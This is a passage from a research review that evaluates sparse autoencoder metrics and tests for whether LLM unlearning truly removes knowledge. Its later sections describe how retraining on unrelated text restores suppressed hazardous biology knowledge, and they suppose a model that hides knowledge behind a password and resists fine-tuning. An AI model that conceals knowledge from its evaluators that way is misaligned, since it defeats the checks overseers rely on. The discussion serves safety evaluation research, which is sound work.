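SAEs might also be useful for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that its output moves towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both steering and the detection of concepts in text. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts all came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so an SAE had supposedly found each one.

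For steering, a language model gave each response a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for producing nonsense that contains the concept.

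| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, beat SAEs at both tasks. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. Prompting, which here means telling the model to include the concept, steered the model far better than any method that used SAEs. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, also did much better.

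Most of the other methods had 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE had only a description of its latent. Wu and colleagues therefore used the same examples to pick the best latent for each concept. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so a latent that is better at detecting a concept is not necessarily better at steering the model towards it.

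Wu and colleagues accept that the automatically generated descriptions are part of the problem, since they tend to describe single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by matching latents to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and keeping the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting.

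This is a real improvement, but the scores are not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the latents most likely to work and used different concepts, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original list of concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. AxBench seems to have underestimated what a well-chosen latent can do, but it may still be a good guide to what someone gets by picking a latent from its published description.

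Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters more when the goal is to study whether latents have the effects their labels suggest than when the goal is only to get the model to talk about baseball.

### Whether interpretability scores predict steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the proxy more directly than AxBench did, by comparing SAEs with one another rather than with other methods. They trained 90 SAEs on three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE for interpretability with SAEBench's automated method and for steering with AxBench's method.

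They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares SAEs in pairs. The two scores agree on a pair if the more interpretable SAE is also better at steering. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs where the scores agree minus the share where they disagree. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Across all 4,005 pairs, tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the scores agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

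If the scores were jointly normal, this tau would correspond to an ordinary correlation r of about 0.45. By the formula in the previous section, the most interpretable of 90 SAEs would then steer about 1.1 standard deviations better than average. This gain is useful, but less than half of what a perfect proxy would give. It is also relative to the average, so even the best SAE might not steer well. The average steering scores were below 0.2 out of 2 on all three models.

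The relationship depended on sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. With only 15 SAEs at each level, none of the last four values is clearly different from zero. The average over the six levels was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Some of the overall agreement may therefore arise because sparsity affects both scores. Someone comparing SAEs of equal sparsity would learn less from the interpretability score than the overall figure suggests.

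Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed, then ranked the latents by the size of the change. Using the best group from each SAE raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328, with gains on the other two models as well. (They picked the group by its steering results, so some of the gain may be luck.)

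In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, Wang and colleagues write that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after this selection. Their evidence is a tau of −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But this tau relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to how well the selected latents steer. Suppose selection raises the steering score of a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.30 (invented figures). The first gains 100% and the second 200%, yet the first still steers better. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from choosing latents carefully, but it doesn't establish that interpretability is irrelevant among the most effective latents.

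The weaker claim, of a tau near 0.3, also has two limits. First, Wang and colleagues used one middle layer in each model, and the relationship could be stronger or weaker in other layers. In AxBench, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, so the layer makes some difference to steering scores. Second, the interpretability score is an average over sampled latents. Smith and colleagues warn that such an average can mislead when every latent counts equally, because a few uninterpretable latents that are active very often hardly lower it. They suggest weighting each latent by how often it is active.

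### What a comparison on one task can show

In AxBench, the linear probe was almost the best method for detection, scoring 0.940, well above the SAE. But it scored only 0.098 on steering, which is worse than the SAE. Which of the two methods seems better at finding a concept's direction therefore depends on the task used to test them.

Success at a task doesn't demonstrate understanding either. The word-count method scored 0.914 on detection without using the model's activations, so a high detection score is weak evidence that any method has explained them. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing performance, the measure they use in their own work, is still a proxy, though they think it is a better one than reconstruction error.

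If an SAE loses to a strong baseline on a task, people doing that task should use the baseline. The loss also counts against the claim that better fidelity has made SAEs useful for that task. It can't show that the latents correspond to nothing in the model, because a correct description of a model might give no advantage at classification.

Poor results on several different tasks are stronger evidence against SAEs than a poor result on one. Smith and colleagues say that their probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They moved away from basic SAE research because other groups had found similar results for probing, unlearning and steering, and because the few successes involved rather contrived tasks. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs do better than other methods. DeepMind's researchers later argued more broadly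 for judging interpretability by proxy tasks.

Marks answers that researchers have chosen tasks badly. He also thinks that when a method that doesn't use interpretability outperforms SAEs, people should lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs. He sees the most promise in cases where nobody has data that isolates the problem. In one experiment, he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by finding the relevant latents, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, so the task was easier than it had looked. Marks still thinks the approach could work on harder problems without such a shortcut.

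Both sides also take discovery seriously as a use, meaning finding things that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. When they checked those sentences, the latent was often right. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the votes differed from 25% of the official labels. On those examples, the latent did considerably better than logistic regression. But the researchers later found that logistic regression could also have led them to the faulty labels.

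Discovery is much harder to score than probing or steering because someone has to notice the pattern, check it by other means, and work out whether a method that needs fewer resources would have found it too. If SAEs are most useful for discovery, the best results of SAE research will be among the hardest to evaluate, and metrics that are easy to compute will provide little information about them.

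## Testing interpretability scores against known features and random baselines

Practical tasks show whether an SAE is useful, but they don't directly show whether it has found the concepts a model uses. Researchers have tried two ways of testing for this without a list of the model's true concepts. One is to build artificial activations from features they chose, train an SAE on them, and count how many of the features it finds. The other is to fix part of the SAE, or of the model under study, at random values, which leaves less or nothing to learn. If a score stays high anyway, a high score is poor evidence of learning.

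### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated each one as a feature. Every artificial activation is a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a random strength around 1. About 20 features are active at once.

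They trained SAEs of four architectures on this data, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The SAEs therefore had exactly the right size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. To check whether an SAE had recovered a feature, they looked for a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.)

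In the simpler version of the data, all features were equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67, yet the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. In the more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

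In the realistic version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, which partly explains how an SAE can reconstruct a lot while missing the rest. In the simpler version, all features are equally common, so the cause is probably crowding. With 3,200 latents in only 100 dimensions, an SAE can combine 20 wrong directions into something close to the right total. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it limits each activation to 20 latents, which leaves fewer ways to make such substitutions. BatchTopK applies that limit only on average.

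They also trained the four architectures at two levels of sparsity on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. Explained variance was a much better guide to feature recovery on this data. In 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight SAEs, the SAE with the higher explained variance also had directions closer to the true features. But a high explained variance still didn't mean that an SAE had recovered the features well. One Matryoshka SAE had an explained variance of 0.84, but the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was only 0.375.

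### How a perfect reconstruction can use the wrong directions

A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the problem precise for a very simple case. Suppose that every activation lies along a single direction v, so x = a·v for some number a, here positive. The natural SAE has one latent with direction v. But take any direction u at right angles to v, and any angle θ between 0° and 90°, and give two latents these directions:

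d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

They add up to 2 cos θ · v, so setting both latents to a / (2 cos θ) reconstructs x exactly. (A mirror-image pair handles negative values of a.) At θ = 80°, each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with v, yet the reconstruction error is zero. This works for any θ and any u, so there are infinitely many perfect SAEs, and two of them can have almost nothing in common.

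If a TopK SAE can use two latents at a time, its training doesn't favour the one correct latent over such a pair. The original ReLU architecture's penalty on the sum of latent sizes would favour the correct latent, because its size is a, while the pair's sizes add up to a / cos θ. Real activations are far more complex than this example, and the proof doesn't show how often training reaches a wrong solution. But *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the training objective can reward merging or splitting features, in which case more data would not fix the problem.

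### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, to compare fully trained SAEs with three random baselines. In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and the SAE learns only when to activate it. In the frozen encoder, what each latent responds to is random, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can change each latent's direction, but the direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

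These are the results for the BatchTopK architecture at an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one latent) | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. It would be fairer to say that the baselines come close. As the table shows, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines, in each case the one that did best, and no single baseline came close on all three metrics. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly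 better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Baselines that only come close to the trained SAE's scores still cast doubt on the metrics. Guessing scores 0.5 on both interpretability and probing, so the best baselines kept over 90% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on interpretability and about 87% on probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the SAE alone can inflate probing scores, because among more than 70,000 latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version, trained or frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the metric hardly distinguished them.

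The baselines may not be entirely random. A direction in the soft-frozen decoder can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder has plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but partial alignment is still possible. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity with a true feature at about 0.31. Probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the result holds under the stricter limit. The frozen decoder in the table also had an advantage, because its random directions came from a distribution fitted to real activations.

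They rightly present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and not as a verdict on SAEs. A score that is nearly the same with and without learning can't show whether learning happened.

### Scores from transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, so the resulting models had learned nothing. They then trained ordinary SAEs on these models' activations and gave 100 latents from each SAE an automated interpretability score.

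In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Explained variance was often similar too. Scores were much lower in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, where the descriptions predicted activations barely better than chance. The scores therefore depend on the same token always entering the network in the same way.

Latents in the random models scored high because they tended to be active on only one token or a few. A latent that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe correctly. The interpretability score is accurate for such a latent, but it measures whether a short description predicts the activations, not whether the model computes anything interesting.

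Heap and colleagues also offer a simple reason why SAEs find such structure in untrained networks. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients z but new directions. Random weights can therefore preserve the sparse structure of language. Toy experiments suggested that random networks may even increase it, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing this structure matters more.

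One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while in random models it tended to stay low. The measure is easy to compute, but it would be a poor target by itself, because the control with random vectors also had a high spread.

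The result doesn't hold for every model. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work at Anthropic on one-layer transformers found that interpretability scores separated the two well. SAEs trained on models of chess games also did considerably better when those models had trained rather than random weights. Heap and colleagues point out that many concepts in language are rare or tied to a particular symbol, but a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be.

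### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, another SAE trained on the same data with a different random seed should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

Part of the problem may be that researchers stop training when reconstruction stops improving. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 5% of its training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that with limited computing power, reconstruction can look finished when the similarity between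 two runs' directions is still within 1.5% of that expected between two random sets. Longer training makes the directions more similar, but the times when latents are active take even longer to match across runs.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports results for a tiny transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between runs kept rising for over 1,000 passes and reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random directions. The random value is therefore about 0.30, well above zero, because each direction is compared with many others and only its best match counts. A reported similarity of 0.3 would be no better than chance. The two papers have such similar titles and findings that a scorer should probably count them as one piece of evidence.

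Agreement of around 30% between runs is less of a problem than it sounds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates, for each latent, the probability that a similar one reappears in a new run. The stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting the next word. The unstable ones contribute little and mostly respond to rare surface forms. As a group, the unstable latents span much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though the individual latents don't reappear. Claims about an SAE as a whole may therefore be reliable even when claims about a particular latent aren't, but people usually interpret and steer with particular latents.

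Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. This would take little compute for small SAEs, and it would reveal differences between runs that fidelity scores don't detect. But agreement is a test of reliability, and two runs could agree on the same "mammal" latent that is inactive on "pig".

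### An audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran three tests on the metrics in SAEBench, which he helped create. He included a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five.

He first measured repeat noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different seeds. He calculated that two SAEs, each scored once, must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. This threshold is 0.008 for the 113-dataset version of probing with five latents, 0.016 for automated interpretability, and 0.035 for the original sparse probing with one latent. TPP with 10 latents removed was too noisy to be useful, because its average score was 0.025 and two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04.

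By this standard, the 0.029 gap in sparse probing between the fully trained SAE and the best frozen one is too small to detect from single scores. Korznikov and colleagues couldn't establish this difference with three seeds for each version either.

Chanin then scored four SAEs of clearly different designs at 28 points during training. A good metric's scores should improve as an SAE trains. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed got worse, so early versions scored higher than finished ones. SCR scores also fell for two of the four SAEs at the standard setting of 10 latents. Longer training might really make concepts harder to separate, much as widening an SAE does. This test alone can't settle that, because it assumes that training improves the property the metric is meant to measure.

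He used the same runs to compare the differences between SAEs with the random variation from one checkpoint to the next. Squared reconstruction error and explained variance were the steadiest measures, with differences 14.2 times as large as the random variation. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for probing on 113 datasets, between 2.8 and 4.2 for the original sparse probing, and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

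He repeated the exercise with four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, training each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores depended on the setting clearly enough to rule out chance. Reconstruction error ranked the four designs in the same order every time. One design also scored best every time on probing with five latents across 113 datasets, but it was not the design that ranked first on reconstruction error. Further repetition cannot show which measure to trust, because both already give consistent results.

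For the last test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where he could calculate their true quality. They covered five architectures and seven levels of sparsity. He measured quality both by how closely the latents' directions matched the true features and by how accurately the latents were active when those features were. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and calculated each one's rank correlation with true quality. Like Kendall's tau, this correlation runs from −1 to 1.

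| Metric | Correlation with true directions | Correlation with true activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of features | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

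Sparse probing tracked the true directions reasonably well. SCR with 10 latents removed also seems to track them among trained SAEs, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin built the perfect SAE by giving its latents the exact directions and activity of the true features. The correlation held among mediocre SAEs and failed at the top of the range, which is extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Anyone who kept using SCR to improve their SAEs would eventually move away from the perfect one.

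With 500 latents removed, SCR ranked the SAEs in roughly the wrong order on both ground-truth measures, which supports Chanin's view that the fall in SCR scores during training is a fault in the metric. The evidence against TPP is less clear, because with the same number removed it agreed with one measure and disagreed with the other. But its correlation was even higher, at +0.71, when the task involved features that the SAEs were too small to represent, so it is probably measuring something other than quality. Chanin advises against using either metric.

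In the audit, reconstruction error is the steadiest measure, and he rates its agreement with the truth on this data as "high", without giving a figure. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, however, SAEs with the same explained variance had recovered anywhere from 7% to 43% of the features. Explained variance is reliable, but it could not be used to tell which SAE had found six times as many features.

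### Why sparse probing tracks the truth but barely separates trained from random

Chanin's audit makes sparse probing look like a fairly valid metric, while the frozen baselines make it look nearly worthless. Both results can be right, because sparse probing uses only the activity of the latents, which comes from the encoder, and not the directions in the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the directions of a real SAE among its latents, so that each latent had the wrong one. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score didn't change. RAVEL, which uses the directions, dropped from 0.697 to 0.290.

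In an SAE trained the normal way, the encoder and decoder improve together, so a test of one is also evidence about the other. This no longer holds when the decoder is frozen. The encoder can still learn which inputs matter, so the probing score stays high even though the decoder's directions are random, which is the causal failure described earlier. If this explanation is right, freezing the encoder should lower the probing score the most, and the frozen encoder did score lowest of the three baselines.

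An SAE with random weights can also score well on sparse probing. Chanin tested one, adjusted to have the same sparsity as a trained SAE. With five latents it scored 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained SAE. That gap is far larger than the variation between repeats, so sparse probing can tell the two apart. But guessing scores 0.5, so the random SAE achieves about 68% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing without any learning. Using a single latent makes the comparison less reliable because the differences are smaller and the noise is larger.

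Sparse probing is therefore somewhat useful for comparing SAEs trained in the usual way, especially in the version with 113 datasets. A score of 0.86 means little unless we know how far it is above the score of a random SAE of the same size and sparsity. Few papers have reported that difference, although Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in only about 12 hours on one GPU.

### The limits of artificial data

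Researchers build artificial activations as sparse sums of fixed directions because they think language models represent concepts that way, and SAEs assume the same. If real models represent some concepts differently, an SAE could pass every artificial test and still miss those concepts. Failure on artificial data is therefore stronger evidence than success, because the data match the SAE's assumption.

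Korznikov and colleagues make the stronger claim that more realistic data would only be harder, which is doubtful. Their features were independent of one another, unlike real features, and that probably makes the task easier. But their 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions also overlap about five times as much as random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, which makes the task harder. Nobody knows how many features a real layer has, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

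On real activations from Gemma, frozen versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one. If these scores can't distinguish learned features from random ones, as Korznikov and colleagues argue, then the trained TopK may have recovered many of Gemma's features or hardly any. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple set-up.

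Results also depend on the details of the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often features were active and how much their strength varied, the correlation of SCR with the true directions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough because he had only five trained SAEs for each variation, but a metric could clearly pass on one artificial dataset and fail on another.

Nobody can use artificial features to check automated interpretability or RAVEL against the truth, because an artificial feature is a random direction with no meaning in words. A language model has nothing to describe, and there are no facts about Paris or Tokyo for RAVEL to edit. For automated interpretability, one of the scores that SAE papers rely on most, the best available evidence is the comparison with random SAEs and random transformers.

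## Testing whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered

Unlearning researchers choose what the model should lose, so unlike SAE researchers, they know what to look for. They can test an unlearned model by trying to recover the knowledge. If it comes back quickly, the model probably never lost it, unless the model learned the answers from the test. Much of the dispute over these tests is about that possibility.

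### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can lower a model's score on the forget set by removing the knowledge from the weights or by suppressing it, which leaves it in the weights but keeps the model from using it in its answers. Zephyr-7B's low WMDP score after unlearning could result from either. The difference matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can retrain them and may undo the suppression.

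Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine that it had been 1949 and that the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

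I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A model that reliably answers questions about Y must have information about Y, so a forget-set score near chance is necessary for removal. It is not sufficient, because a model that answers badly can still have some or all of that information.

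### The split-fact test

Deeb and Roger start with independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They apply unlearning to all the facts and split them at random into a training group and a held-out group. They then retrain the unlearned model on the training group and test it on the held-out group. If the facts are independent, retraining can get the model to answer this kind of question again, but it can't teach the model the held-out answers.

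Here is an example with invented figures, for questions with four options:

| Stage | Accuracy on the held-out facts |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After unlearning | 28% |
| Unlearned model after retraining on the other facts | 64% |
| Original model after the same retraining | 72% |

Accuracy rises from 28% to 64% after retraining on other facts, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The forget-set score alone would suggest that unlearning had worked, because 28% is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger summarise this with a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after retraining, or 64/72 = 89%. This denominator allows for any benefit from practising the question format.

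Guessing inflates the recovery rate. A model with no knowledge left would still answer 25% of questions correctly by guessing, which here gives a recovery rate of 35% instead of 0%. The unlearned model regained 39 of the 47 percentage points above the guessing level, or 83%.

### What Deeb and Roger found

The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, with four datasets. Three contained facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little overlap, and a version of WMDP without skill-based questions and near-duplicates. The fourth, Random Birthdays, paired invented names with random birth years, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. Unlearning used ordinary text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

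The study compared three unlearning methods: RMU, from the WMDP paper; gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the forget set worse while preserving its predictions on the retain set; and training on random wrong answers. For the main results, the study set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

For the facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On the dataset of years, accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set (the knowledge the model should keep) to 25%.

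On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers fell below 35%. Since no model can score above 100%, their accuracy was also below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so by this test the two methods came close to removing the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger originally reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names in the dataset, they replaced the duplicates and the result changed. Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* still has the older conclusion that no technique came close to halving accuracy on any of the datasets.

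The corrected result makes the test more convincing, because if every method failed, the test might be impossible to pass. The researchers also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Accuracy dropped from 98% to 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining.

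### When the split-fact test could be wrong

A commenter on Roger's post suggested that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap whose shape might let the model infer the missing facts after a little retraining on the subject. Roger replied that an attacker or a misaligned model might be able to use such a gap too. His reply seems right, because if the shape of the gap reveals the missing facts, the weights still contain information about them, and the definition of removal isn't met.

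The opposite error, passing a model that still has the knowledge, is more worrying. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. Another comment under the post describes a model that reveals its knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, it would pass the test with all its knowledge intact. Deeb and Roger accept that their test can't guarantee that knowledge has been removed. The test also can't assess whether a skill such as programming has been removed, because the skill doesn't divide into independent facts.

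### Changing the questions and training on unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, began with a weaker kind of test that leaves the weights alone. They reworded questions, translated them, or put five solved questions from another subject in front of them. They then tried fine-tuning the unlearned models on general web text. These are their results for WMDP's biology questions:

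| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | Best result with changed questions | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 22.0% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 27.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | no meaningful recovery | 72.0% |

Doshi and Stickland counted any output other than a letter as wrong, so scores after unlearning can be below the 25% expected from guessing. This makes some of the increases in accuracy look more dramatic than they are. The largest increase, 1,750%, came from changing WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which raised one model's accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, still worse than guessing.

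Accuracy on only the questions a model answered is more informative. Zephyr with LLMU answered about 27% of the biology questions and got 68.9% of those right, compared with 66.5% for the original model. It may have answered the easier ones, but it clearly retained a good deal of biology knowledge. Most of the drop in its score came from failing to give an answer letter.

For Llama 3 with RMU, changing the questions had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but training on general web text restored it to its original level. Such text is very unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of specialised answers, so RMU had probably suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. A scorer who had only changed the questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, so the failure of a set of prompts to recover knowledge is weak evidence that it was removed.

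Testing in only one language can miss knowledge that the model still has in others. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others and can even reinforce harmful content in them.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that unlearned models retrained on harmless text again produced content they were meant to forget, an effect they named "benign relearning". One model produced harmful biological information after retraining on public medical articles. Another produced passages it had memorised word for word after retraining on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter. They conclude that the unlearning methods suppress a model's output without robustly removing the knowledge. The Harry Potter result is the stronger evidence that knowledge remained, because general articles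 about the novels don't contain long passages from them, whereas medical articles may contain some of the biology that the model was meant to forget.

### Newer unlearning methods

These findings date from 2024, and researchers have since designed methods to resist retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines why harmless text restores unlearned knowledge, an effect called benign relearning, and finds that shared sentence structure matters more than a shared topic, which plays only a limited part. Using more varied sentence structures in the forget set consistently suppressed the effect, and also made unlearning faster and less damaging to the model's general abilities. However, a method that blocks one way of recovering knowledge may still leave that knowledge in the model.

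In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied the problem in image classifiers, which are small enough that the researchers could train a reference model from scratch without the forget set. They tried to make a classifier forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, but with many unlearning methods it returned to nearly 100% after further training on the retain set alone. The reference model stayed at 50% after the same training, so the retain set could not have taught the classifier those pictures.

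Siddiqui and colleagues also noticed that unlearned models resisted retraining better when their weights were further from those of the original model. They designed methods that deliberately increase this distance, and the resulting models were much more resistant than those produced by earlier methods. Optimising this easily computed proxy therefore improved the target property in this case, although the metric could be gamed, because weights can move a long way without any knowledge disappearing. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, and the methods might not work as well for facts in a language model.

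No newer method can yet guarantee removal. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's open challenges.

### The argument that recovery tests are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) question much of this evidence in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, arguing that the usual tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

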